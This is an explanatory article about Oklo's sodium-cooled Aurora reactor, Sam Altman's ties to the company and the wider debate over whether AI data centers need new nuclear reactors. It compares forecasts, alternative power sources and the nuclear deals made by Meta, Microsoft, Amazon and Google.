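# Oklo and the debate over nuclear power for AI data centers

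## How Oklo came to stand for nuclear-powered AI

Oklo Inc. is a nuclear power company based in Santa Clara, California. It plans to build and own small reactors and sell their electricity, with data centers among its main intended customers. Jacob and Caroline DeWitte, who both hold graduate degrees in nuclear engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the company in 2013. They named it after a region of Gabon where uranium deposits sustained chain reactions about 1.7 billion years ago. As of December 2026, Oklo has not sold any electricity from a reactor. It is still one of the best-known companies in the debate over how to power AI, largely because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was its chairman for ten years.

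### Basic concepts

Megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, 1,000 megawatts) measure power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity. Megawatt-hours and terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours) measure energy, the amount delivered over time. How much energy a plant of a given power generates in a year depends on its capacity factor, which is its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power in every hour. A 75-megawatt reactor running at full power all year would generate about 0.66 terawatt-hours. At a capacity factor of 90%, which American reactors typically reach, it would generate 0.59. A solar farm with the same rating and a capacity factor of 25% would generate 0.16.

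Firm power is electricity available at any hour, whatever the weather. Nuclear, gas and coal plants provide it, while wind and solar farms need storage or backup to do so. Data centers run day and night, so their owners have taken an interest in reactors. They can buy power from an existing nuclear plant, pay for an upgrade that raises its output (an uprate), or support the restart of a closed plant or the construction of a new reactor. Many new designs are small modular reactors (SMRs), units of up to about 300 megawatts that developers hope to assemble largely from factory-made parts.

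Several of these designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, a fuel that is hard to get. Today's American reactors run on uranium that contains less than 5% uranium-235, the readily fissile isotope. HALEU contains between 5% and 20%, and the higher share allows a smaller core. Oklo warned investors in its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to the US securities regulator, that HALEU is not currently available at scale.

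A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on set terms, which a developer can show to a lender as evidence of future income. A letter of intent or a framework agreement often doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything, although the announced capacity may be just as large.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, but the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the national laboratories, can authorize certain test and pilot reactors itself. Executive orders in May 2025 directed federal agencies to speed up advanced reactors, in part to supply AI data centers. That August, the DOE picked Oklo's first power plant, in Idaho, for its pilot program, so Oklo can seek DOE authorization for it first. Oklo still intends to apply for NRC licenses and expects the experience in Idaho to support those applications.

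### A company that sells power

Designers of large reactors have traditionally sold or licensed their designs to utilities, which built and ran the plants and carried the costs. Oklo plans to design, build, own and operate its plants, and to earn its revenue from power purchase agreements, as wind and solar developers do. The company argues that a designer who must also run the plant for decades has good reason to make it cheap to maintain and license, whereas one who sells the design can leave those costs to the buyer. The model appeals to data center companies because they can buy nuclear electricity without having to operate a reactor.

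The drawback is that Oklo has to pay for construction overruns. The company acknowledged this in its annual report, where it also said there is little precedent for an independent developer building and running fission plants on this model. Its operating expenses rose from $52.8 million in 2024 to $139.3 million in 2025, before it had sold any power.

Oklo's planned reactor, Aurora, would produce 75 megawatts and use liquid sodium as its coolant. In any fission reactor, neutrons split heavy atoms, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split further atoms. Most power reactors use water to carry off the heat and to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Aurora is a fast reactor, which leaves the neutrons at high speed. It needs more concentrated fuel to keep the chain reaction going, which is why it uses HALEU. Fast neutrons can also draw energy from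 heavy atoms that conventional reactors leave behind in their used fuel, so Oklo hopes to run later Auroras on recycled fuel.

Sodium suits a fast reactor because it slows neutrons very little and stays liquid at high temperatures without being pressurized. It also burns in air and reacts violently with water, so leaks are a serious hazard. Aurora's core will sit below ground in a pool of molten sodium, which will carry heat from the core to make steam that drives a turbine. If the core overheats, its materials expand, more neutrons escape and the chain reaction weakens without an operator acting.

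The US government ran a reactor of this type, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), in Idaho from 1964 to 1994, and tests there demonstrated the self-limiting behavior that Oklo relies on. Aurora's sodium pool and metallic fuel are based on EBR-II's. EBR-II's record is good evidence for the physics, but because it was a government experiment, it is much weaker evidence for what a commercial copy would cost. The first Aurora will use HALEU recovered from used EBR-II fuel, of which the DOE has awarded Oklo five metric tons. For later plants, Oklo has signed contracts with the enrichment company Centrus, with deliveries due to begin in 2029 (Oklo, 2026).

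Oklo's original Aurora design, submitted to the NRC in March 2020, was for a microreactor of about 1.5 megawatts. Heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cool end, would have carried heat out of the core without pumps. The core would have run for 20 years on a single load of fuel. After the NRC denied the application in 2022, Oklo kept the name but moved to a very different design modeled on EBR-II.

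The planned output grew as well. In late 2024 Oklo described a range of 15 to 50 megawatts. A few months later it settled on 75, a size that Quartr's *Oklo (OKLO) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2025) linked to demand from AI data centers and industry. Oklo now mentions 100 megawatts or more as a possibility. A 1.5-megawatt reactor could serve a remote settlement, while a row of 75-megawatt reactors, each fifty times as large, could supply a data center campus. Oklo broke ground on the first of these, Aurora-INL at Idaho National Laboratory, in September 2025 and aims to start it up in 2028.

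### Altman, AltC and Switch

Altman was involved with Oklo before the AI boom. The company went through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator where he was president, according to Axios' *Switch to buy 12 GW of nuclear from Oklo for data centers*. Nuclear News' *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair* (2025) reports that his investment fund, Hydrazine Capital, put money into the company and that he became Oklo's chairman in 2015. He co-founded OpenAI that same year, seven years before ChatGPT was released. His stated interest was in cheap energy generally. Fortune (2023) cited an interview in which he called a lower cost of energy one of the key enablers of a better future.

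In July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Oklo agreed to merge with AltC Acquisition Corp., a special purpose acquisition company. Such a company is a shell that lists its own shares, then looks for a private business to merge with. The private business gets a stock market listing and whatever money remains in the shell. Altman had founded AltC in 2021 with Michael Klein, a former Citigroup banker, so he was involved with both companies. Luckbox's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Fuels Oklo's Public Debut with SPAC Merger* noted this and put his reported stake in the merged company at 7%. The merger closed on May 9, 2024 and raised about $306 million.

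Shares began trading under Oklo's name the next day and closed at $8.45, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's nuclear energy company Oklo plunges 54% in NYSE debut*. A 54% drop implies a starting price of a little over $18, presumably AltC's last price before the change of name. Measured from the day's opening price of $15.50, reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Oklo shares crater on first day of trading* (2024), the drop was about 45%. AFP's *Sam Altman-backed nuclear start-up crashes after Wall Street debut* (2024) noted that AltC's shares had gained more than 72% since the deal was announced. The first day's fall more than erased that gain. Reports of the company's total value ranged from $364 million to $1.4 billion. The lower figure implies only about 43 million shares at the closing price, so it probably left out much of the stock.

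By then Oklo was collecting letters of intent from Diamondback Energy, a Texas oil producer, and from two data center companies, Equinix and the firm now called Prometheus Hyperscale. Equinix's letter was for 500 megawatts and came with a $25 million prepayment, as Quartr noted. In November 2024 Oklo put the total for all its prospective customers at 2,100 megawatts.

A month later, Oklo announced a deal almost six times that size. Switch, a data center company based in Las Vegas, signed a non-binding "Master Power Agreement" for 12 gigawatts of Aurora plants by 2044. According to World Nuclear News' *Oklo signs power agreement with data centre developer*, the two companies expect to sign separate, binding power purchase agreements for individual projects under this framework.

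The framework is far from an order. Supplying twelve gigawatts would take 160 Auroras of 75 megawatts each, or ten a year for sixteen years if the first one starts on time in 2028. World Nuclear News reported that Switch's data centers used nearly 984 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 112 megawatts, so the framework covers roughly a hundred times as much electricity as Switch was using. Switch may grow a great deal, but no one has promised under the framework to buy the output of even one reactor. In its annual report of March 2026, Oklo described the deal as one of the largest corporate power purchase agreements in history, but also said that it had not entered into a binding power purchase agreement with any customer.

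Altman stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April 2025, and Jacob DeWitte took over. In Oklo's statement, Altman linked the timing to the company's search for partners, particularly in AI, and the company named OpenAI as a possible one. *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* (Dalton, 2025) reported that Altman, who also ran OpenAI, left to avoid a conflict of interest ahead of talks between the two companies on an energy supply agreement. Oklo's shares fell 12% in after-hours trading that evening, according to NBC Miami's *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair*, which also noted that Oklo had yet to sign a contract with any of the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers.

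No agreement between OpenAI and Oklo has become public since then. The prospective customers Oklo named in March 2026 were Meta, Equinix, Diamondback, Prometheus Hyperscale and Switch. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, agreed in January 2026 to pay in advance for Oklo's power.

### The share price and the symbol

Oklo has no electricity to sell, so investors value it mostly on its prospects, and its share price has swung as a result. The price was $33.39 at the end of February 2025, when Oklo bought a small radioisotope company, largely with stock. In December 2025 it sold 3.4 million new shares at an average of $88.29, more than ten times the closing price on its first day of trading. Those sales raised $300 million in four weeks, about as much as the entire merger had.

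The stock has since lost most of that gain. It closed at $19.20 on November 5, 2026 (Wilder 2026, *Oklo (NYSE:OKLO) Shares Gap Up on Strong Earnings*), then recovered somewhat after the company's quarterly results and stood at $22.68 on December 2 (Earnings Feed, *OKLO*). That is 74% below the average price of the December 2025 sales, though still well over twice the first-day close. People who bought near the top have lost most of their money. Oklo itself benefited because it had issued shares while they were expensive, and it held $3.1 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September 2026 (AlphaSense, *Oklo Inc Earnings*).

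Oklo drew this much attention without leading in licensing. When Axios reported the Switch deal, it named Kairos Power, X-energy, TerraPower and NuScale as other developers of advanced reactors, and at least two of them were clearly ahead of Oklo with the NRC. The commission had certified a NuScale design in January 2023 and granted Kairos a construction permit for a test reactor that December. Oklo acknowledged in March 2026 that it had not yet submitted its new application. Its first completed reactor, a small isotope test unit in Texas called Groves, did not reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) until August 2026 and was not built to sell power.

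Oklo probably came to stand for nuclear-powered AI mostly because of Altman. CNBC's and AFP's headlines about its stock market debut both begin with his name, and AFP's does not mention Oklo. Altman headed OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, and chaired Oklo for ten years, so reporters could tell the story of AI's demand for electricity through one person. The listing also helped, because it gave the public shares to buy and the financial press a price to follow. It was not enough by itself, since NuScale had been publicly traded since 2022 and already had a certified reactor design, but did not become the same kind of symbol.

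Oklo's business model also shaped its publicity. A developer that sells reactor designs has mostly regulatory milestones to announce, and few people outside the industry can judge those. Oklo planned to sell power, so it could announce agreements to supply gigawatts to named data center companies years before it had a license to build the plants.

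## Four views on whether AI needs new reactors

Oklo's agreements with data center companies make sense if AI growth will need a lot of new firm power and if small reactors are a good way to supply it. People disagree about both. Some expect data centers to buy small reactors in large numbers. Others expect nuclear power to help mainly through existing plants, or think gas, solar and batteries will meet the need sooner. Still others doubt the demand forecasts or think data centers could cut their use in the few hours when the grid is short of power. These views overlap, and Altman holds more than one.

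### How much electricity data centers will need

Data centers use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put their 2025 consumption at about 485 terawatt-hours, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). In November 2026, the IEA projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. AI's share of the increase equals an average draw of about 44 gigawatts, or the output of some 650 Auroras.

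The IEA expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centers than local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead. S&P Global (2026) also names the grid as the main obstacle in the United States, where it expects data center capacity to more than double between 2026 and 2030.

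Forecasts of how much power American AI will need vary widely. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI gave a range of 30 to 80 gigawatts by 2030, used 100 gigawatts as an aggressive case, and noted that some estimates reach about 250. Epoch AI's Ostrovsky wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (July 2026) that demand could reach 100 gigawatts if the trend continues.

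The higher forecasts are hard to reconcile with the IEA's. Data centers drawing a hundred gigawatts all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, almost as much as the agency expects for every data center in the world. Part of the gap exists because data centers usually draw less than their maximum capacity. Some of the planned capacity will also never be built. A utility that plans for the highest forecast could therefore build far too much.

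Demand is also more concentrated than national totals show. Data centers used 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to figures in the Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025). A country with plenty of power overall can still lack spare power where developers want to build.

### The case for new small reactors

At a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, a few weeks after he stepped down as Oklo's chairman, Altman argued that the supply of energy would eventually limit how much AI there could be. He told Senator Ted Budd that chips and network equipment would become cheaper as robots came to make them, but that "an electron is an electron", so the cost of AI would converge to the cost of energy. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, published the exchange. Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), was less emphatic,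 listing energy alongside chips, training data and supercomputers as things AI needs more of.

In today's leading data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power, according to Epoch AI. Chip prices would have to fall by 90% for the two costs to match, if nothing else changed. But chips' energy efficiency also rises by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reduces the electricity needed for each calculation. Energy will dominate the cost of AI only if chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient.

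Michael Intrator, who runs the AI data center company CoreWeave, made a more immediate argument at the same hearing. He said that the existing power system has some spare capacity, that data centers will use it up, and that the industry will then have to work out how to bring new power online. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* takes a similar position. It cites industry tracking that shows over 80 gigawatts of American data center capacity that could come online by 2030.

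If so, reactors are attractive because they run day and night and emit no carbon dioxide, which matters to technology companies with climate targets. Jacob DeWitte has built Oklo around a further advantage of small reactors, which is that a customer can add identical units as a campus grows and keep the others running when one stops for maintenance. Each copy should also be faster and cheaper to build, although no one has yet built enough small reactors to show this.

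The weakness is timing. Meta expects to open the first phase of a new data center by early 2028, and Ostrovsky gives its capacity as 1.7 gigawatts. That equals the capacity of 23 Auroras, and Oklo hopes to start up its first in 2028. The size of the largest AI data center has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

When Senator John Curtis asked how to protect ordinary customers from rising bills, Altman called for much more generation. He said that probably meant more natural gas in the short term, with solar for some uses. He hoped for advanced fission and fusion in the medium term.

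### The case for existing nuclear plants

Existing nuclear plants avoid many of the problems of new designs. They have a license, a grid connection and experienced staff, and they run on fuel that suppliers already make in quantity. Constellation, the largest owner of American reactors, is relying on these advantages in its plan to restart a unit at Three Mile Island and sell the power to Microsoft. Raising the output of an existing reactor, called an uprate, is usually a smaller job than a restart. The owner replaces parts such as turbines and pumps, or shows the regulator that the reactor can safely run at a higher power.

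A data center can also sit next to a working plant and take power from it directly. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that several participants at a federal conference in late 2024 recommended this as a way to connect sooner. Some utilities were quoting waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection.

Owners have set out to restart three closed plants, in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa, with a combined output of a little over 2 gigawatts. A May 2025 executive order set a goal of 5 gigawatts of uprates by 2030. Together, the restarts and uprates would supply about as much power as 95 Auroras, without depending on an untested reactor or on HALEU. They would still cover less than a quarter of the lowest figure in Epoch AI's range.

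Critics also question whether buying power from an existing plant helps at all. If a data center buys the output of a reactor that already supplies a city, the city must get its electricity elsewhere, quite possibly from a gas plant. The purchase adds to supply only if it pays for an uprate or a restart, or keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed. Norris and colleagues note that the industry does not regard siting data centers beside power plants as a long-term solution for the whole system.

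This is a good case for using existing plants first, but the supply of plants to restart or upgrade will run out, so it is a weaker argument against new reactors.

### The case for gas, solar and batteries

In December 2025, Epoch AI examined whether the United States could supply 100 gigawatts, its aggressive case, without waiting for new reactors. It concluded that power shortages would probably add months, not years, to data center construction.

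Much of the power in this calculation comes from gas. Epoch AI added up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, and got more than 200 gigawatts by 2030. Much less than that will be available to American data centers. US customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens', and grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand. If the US share of turbines is between 20% and 40%, 200 gigawatts of turbines would give the country 32 to 64 gigawatts at peak demand, and AI companies would have to compete for those turbines with every other American buyer.

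Epoch AI expects AI companies to win that competition because power is a small part of their costs. Even if the price of power tripled, they would still spend far more on chips. They already pay extra for speed. Small turbines based on jet engines can cost over 50% more than the larger combined-cycle plants that utilities prefer, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation instead of 36 to 48. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky.

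Solar is harder to match to a data center. At the 2024 rate of 40 gigawatts a year, the United States would install 200 gigawatts in five years, but Epoch AI estimates that this could support only a fifth as much data center load, or 40 gigawatts. Batteries can store solar power for the evening, but most run down after a few hours. Some researchers have proposed powering data centers in the Southwest with off-grid systems of solar panels, batteries and backup gas, which might take about two years to build. As of late 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

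What companies have built supports the case for gas more than the case for solar. Ostrovsky estimates that data centers got roughly 65% of their power from nonrenewable sources in 2026, up from 60% in 2020, against about 57% for the US grid as a whole. (The grid figure is close to the 56% that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the Senate for carbon-based electricity, so "nonrenewable" here seems to mean fossil fuels and exclude nuclear.) Deloitte also found that more gas generation had met most of the recent growth in the leading data center markets.

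Gas has its own problems. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's gas turbines. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, which favors gas, estimates that data centers will require US gas production to rise by 10% to 20% by 2030, and that new export terminals will add about as much demand. This could raise gas prices. Gas plants also emit carbon dioxide for as long as they run, so companies that rely on them will struggle to meet their climate targets.

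Supporters of new reactors can accept nearly all of Epoch AI's calculation, because it ends in 2030. S&P Global describes on-site gas as a bridge that powers data centers until they are connected to the grid. But a data center with a grid connection no longer needs its own reactor, and a gas plant built in 2027 can run for decades. The longer reactors take to arrive, the more of their potential customers will already get power from another source.

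Epoch AI's cost comparison helps the case for nuclear power in one respect. If AI companies can afford to pay triple for power, they can afford an expensive reactor, provided it is ready when they need it.

### The case that demand is overstated or flexible

Early estimates of AI's energy use often ran high because analysts multiplied the number of chips by the most power each could draw and assumed that all of them ran all the time, as a speaker in a discussion published by Lawfare explained. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who have studied data center energy use for many years, complain in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor.

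The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni objected to the goal itself. In *AI Doesn't Need More Energy — It Needs Less Concentration of Power* (2025), she replied to Altman's testimony by linking it to Silicon Valley's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, systems that could do any task as well as a person. On this view, high energy demand results from a choice about what kind of AI to build.

These are good reasons to distrust the highest forecasts, but demand is clearly growing fast. AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Ostrovsky reports that their power requirements have been roughly doubling every year.

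A stronger argument is that the existing grid could meet much of the growth in demand if data centers were flexible. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of their equipment sits idle for most of the year. Norris and colleagues at Duke University studied 22 regions that cover 95% of the country's peak demand and found that average demand was only 53% of the peak.

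The Duke team used hourly records from 2016 to 2024 to estimate how much new load each region could take without exceeding its past seasonal peaks. They added a constant load to every hour's demand. Whenever the total exceeded the highest summer or winter demand on record, the new load was reduced by the excess. For example, if a region's peak is 100 gigawatts and the new load is 10, the new load would drop by 4 gigawatts in an hour when other customers use 94.

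The team then divided the energy lost in a year by what the new load would have used at full power. This gave a curtailment rate:

curtailment rate = sum of hourly cuts ÷ (new load × hours in the year)

For each region, Norris and colleagues calculated the new load that would produce a chosen average rate over the nine years. The table gives their national results.

| Curtailment rate | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
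|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

At the lowest rate, the lost energy equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but most cuts are partial. On average, at least half of the new load keeps running in 88% of the affected hours. A data center could run a backup generator, move work to another site or delay jobs such as model training. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips would be much better off losing 0.25% of their annual use than waiting years for a connection.

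The calculation leaves out the limits of transmission lines, so a region may have spare power that cannot reach the data center. It also leaves out how long power plants take to start up and change their output. However, Utility Dive pointed out that the researchers did not count reserve capacity that might make room for more load. The Duke team warned that the country would still need new peaking plants and grid expansion.

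The harshest criticism came from Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, the largest US grid operator. The Duke team had found the most room in PJM, 18 gigawatts at a rate of 0.5%. The monitor calculated that large data centers that promise to cut back but bring no new generation could add as much as $5.48 billion a year to capacity costs, the payments that keep enough plants available for peak demand. Bloomberg's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025) reported that this could cost utility customers billions.

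Data center companies have been wary too. PJM proposed to let them avoid capacity charges if they accepted cuts to their power in emergencies, and to make participation compulsory if too few volunteered. According to Epoch AI, the companies objected that existing customers faced no such obligation.

Google has gone further than most, with agreements to make data centers in Indiana and Tennessee flexible. It also funded *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins, 2025), which presents flexibility as a faster and cheaper route to power. It later hired Norris, according to Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. Google has an interest in quicker connections, but its agreements still count as evidence because it will lose computing power when its own computers have to slow down. A follow-up from Duke's Nicholas Institute (2026) adds the economics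 of planning and running power plants over the next five to ten years, which the original study left out.

Even if the Duke figures are right, they describe only spare capacity at peak demand, and the new load would need electricity all year. Seventy-six gigawatts of nearly constant load would use about 660 terawatt-hours annually. Existing plants would have to run for more hours to supply it, and many of the plants that could do so burn gas or coal. Flexibility can therefore delay the need for new power plants, but a company that wants low-carbon electricity would still have a reason to buy from a reactor.

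### Whether a steady reactor suits an AI load

Reactors and data centers both run around the clock, so supporters of nuclear power often call them a natural match. But AI workloads can change a data center's demand very quickly, while a reactor has to change its output gradually to keep its fuel and coolant within safe temperatures. Running a reactor at half power also costs almost as much as running it at full power, so adjusting its output to follow demand closely would make each megawatt-hour more expensive.

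In *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors*, Badakhshan, Jacob and colleagues (2026) simulated one solution, pairing a small reactor with a battery at a data center that drew up to 60 megawatts. They connected the data center to a standard model of a power grid. The battery responded almost at once to sudden changes, and the reactor adjusted more slowly. When faults occurred elsewhere on the grid, voltage and frequency at the data center varied less and recovered faster than without the reactor and battery.

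The simulation suggests the combination could work, but it was an easy test. The researchers based the computing load on records of ordinary processors at Google, averaged over five minutes, which would hide the rapid swings of AI training. They calibrated the reactor model with data from a water-cooled design, but Aurora is cooled by sodium. They also did not test the battery by itself, so the battery may account for most of the result.

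Reactors also have to stop for refueling and repairs. A capacity factor of 90% is equivalent to about five weeks a year without output. A data center that relied on a single Aurora would need another source of power for those weeks. A site with several Auroras could stagger their shutdowns, but it would still need a spare reactor or a grid connection to keep its full supply. Most operators of data centers with reactors will probably want a grid connection anyway, for backup and to sell surplus power, so on-site reactors do less to avoid the wait to connect to the grid than they first appear to.

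### Where the views part

The disagreement is about the 2030s, since hardly anyone in this debate thinks that new reactors can power the data centers opening now. It is partly about how firmly the buyers have committed themselves. A technology company that must pay for a reactor's output has risked money on its belief that other sources will fall short, while one that has signed a letter of intent has risked very little. People also disagree about whether small reactors can be ready soon enough, and at a low enough price, to win customers before gas plants, solar farms and new grid connections do.

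## What the technology companies have agreed to buy

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all backed nuclear power for their data centers, but their commitments differ widely. Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of a reactor that had already run for decades. Amazon bought a stake in a company that designs reactors. Google ordered a series of small reactors, and a public utility will buy the electricity from the first one. Meta agreed to pay Oklo in advance for power from a campus that Oklo has no obligation to build.

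How much a buyer risks depends on when it pays. Under an ordinary power purchase agreement, the buyer pays nothing until the plant delivers electricity, so the plant's owner has to raise the money for construction and bears most of the cost of a delay. The contract may also require the owner to pay damages, or let the buyer cancel if the plant is very late. A buyer that pays in advance can lose its money if the plant fails, unless it has negotiated a refund. A shareholder in the developer can lose its whole stake, but it also gains if the developer sells reactors to others.

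The table compares the four deals. The companies have published little about what happens if a plant is late, so the row on delays is an inference from how each company pays.

| | Meta–Oklo | Microsoft–Constellation | Amazon–X-energy | Google–Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | New, Ohio | Restart, Pennsylvania | New, Washington State | New, first one in Tennessee |
| Capacity | Up to 1,200 MW | 835 MW | 320 MW, later up to 960 MW | 50 MW, later 500 MW |
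| Target for first power | 2030 | 2027 | 2030s | 2030 |
| What is binding | Prepayment and reserved capacity | 20-year power purchase agreement | Equity investment | Utility's power purchase agreement for the first plant |
| Who pays before power flows | Meta and Oklo's shareholders | Constellation, with a federal loan | Amazon and X-energy's other investors | Kairos and its backers |
| Who loses if the plant is late | Oklo, and Meta on its prepayment | Mainly Constellation | The plant's owner and X-energy's investors | Mainly Kairos |
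| Status in late 2026 | Early development, some fuel ordered | Repairs and licensing well advanced | Planning | First power plant under construction |

### Meta and Oklo

Oklo announced its agreement with Meta in January 2026. It plans to build on 206 acres in Pike County, southern Ohio, that once belonged to the Department of Energy. The campus would supply up to 1.2 gigawatts, which would take sixteen Aurora reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). In 2023, Oklo planned to build two 15-megawatt reactors in the area, so the planned capacity has grown fortyfold. The electricity would go into the regional grid run by PJM and support Meta's data centers in the area, including a large AI site in New Albany, Ohio.

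The prepayment is the unusual part of the deal. A reactor developer has to order HALEU years before it can sell electricity, and enrichment companies want money early to expand. Orrick's *Oklo, Meta Announce Agreement in Support of 1.2 GW Nuclear Energy Development* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised Oklo, describes the mechanism as the first of its kind and specifically mentions early funds for fuel. Oklo said in November 2026 that Meta's prepayment supported its fuel contracts with Centrus.

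Oklo's announcement did not give the size of the prepayment, the price of the power or the terms of any refund, so it is hard to tell how much money Meta is risking. Oklo's shareholders are also paying before the company delivers any power. Oklo raised $2.3 billion by selling stock in the first nine months of 2026, according to AlphaSense.

On its quarterly call in November, Oklo said that the prepayment and the capacity reservation were binding, but that the agreement was not a binding commitment to build the reactor. This is why Oklo could still report in March that it had no binding power purchase agreement. Meta has paid for a claim on future power, but the two companies still have to agree on the terms of the purchase. Meta's commitment is firmer than the Switch framework but much weaker than a contract for the output of sixteen reactors.

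The original schedule had pre-construction work and site studies starting in 2026, the first phase running as early as 2030, and the whole campus finished by 2034. A report in August 2026 put pre-construction in 2027 and groundbreaking in 2028. Oklo's fact sheets from April (Oklo, 2026) and July (Oklo, 2026) do not show that delay. Both give 2026 for the start of site development and 2034 for full output, but neither gives a date for first power in Ohio.

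The official schedule had not slipped as of July, but a 2030 start in Ohio looks optimistic. Oklo now expects Aurora-INL to come online in 2028 or 2029, three to four years after groundbreaking. If Oklo breaks ground in Ohio in 2028 and builds at the same pace, the first reactor there will start in 2031 or 2032. To finish by 2034, it would have to complete the other fifteen in two or three years.

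The campus also needs a connection to the grid. PJM studies proposed plants in groups to determine what new lines and equipment they need. In August 2026, it dropped a 750-megawatt Oklo project that combined more than one technology from its study. *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM did so because Oklo had never shown that the project could stay connected during a sudden drop in voltage. Grid operators require this because a fault on one line can briefly lower the voltage over a wide area, and if many plants disconnect at once, the result can be a blackout.

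Oklo asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the regional grids, to order PJM to reinstate the project. In November, Oklo said that PJM was considering 900 megawatts of Oklo's capacity in the 2026 study. Even if all of that is for Pike County, it is only three quarters of the planned campus.

### Microsoft and Three Mile Island

In September 2024, Constellation and Microsoft agreed to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania under a 20-year power purchase agreement (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). The plant's other reactor, Unit 2, partly melted down in 1979, but Unit 1 kept running until its owner closed it in 2019. Constellation has renamed Unit 1 the Crane Clean Energy Center and expects it to return 835 megawatts to the grid in 2027.

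Constellation has to pay for the repairs, retrain the staff and get the regulator's approval before Microsoft receives any power. The DOE lent it $1 billion for the work in 2025, so taxpayers could share the losses if the project fails badly enough for Constellation to default. A delay would hurt Microsoft less, because its data centers can keep drawing power from the grid, but it would have to find other low-carbon electricity to meet its climate targets.

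Crane's grid connection proved harder to restore than its reactor. PJM agreed that the plant could reconnect from 2027, but calculated that the transmission upgrades needed to deliver all its power safely might not be finished until after 2030. Crane therefore risked running for years without being able to sell its full output.

Constellation found a way around this at Eddystone, a plant near Philadelphia that can burn two fuels. A power plant in PJM can hold capacity interconnection rights, which let it deliver a set amount of power when the grid needs it and earn capacity payments. Constellation had planned to close two Eddystone units, which held 760 megawatts of these rights, in 2025, but the DOE issued emergency orders to keep them open. Constellation argued that it could comply with the orders without the rights. It would still sell the units' electricity when needed, but the units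 would no longer take part in the capacity market.

On June 1, 2026, FERC granted a waiver that lets Constellation transfer the rights, which cover 91% of the reactor's output, to Crane. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026), FERC found that the transfer could make Crane fully operational before the end of 2030. The waiver improves the odds of full output in 2027 but doesn't guarantee it.

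Licensing has gone more smoothly. In September 2026 the NRC and the DOE's loan office completed their environmental review and found the Crane restart would have no significant impact. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), Constellation said the project was ahead of schedule. It had also asked the NRC for one exemption and three license amendments, which would let the reactor run until its old license expires in April 2034. A 20-year contract starting in 2027 would last until 2047, so Constellation will need to renew the license to fulfill it. The company has said it will seek to operate the reactor until 2054.

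Restarts carry some risk. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). At Palisades in Michigan, which is further along than Crane, the owner began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused after a fuel assembly tilted. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, says owners are not spending enough on safety. Most American plants date from 1970 to 1990, and their designers planned for the storms and floods of that era.

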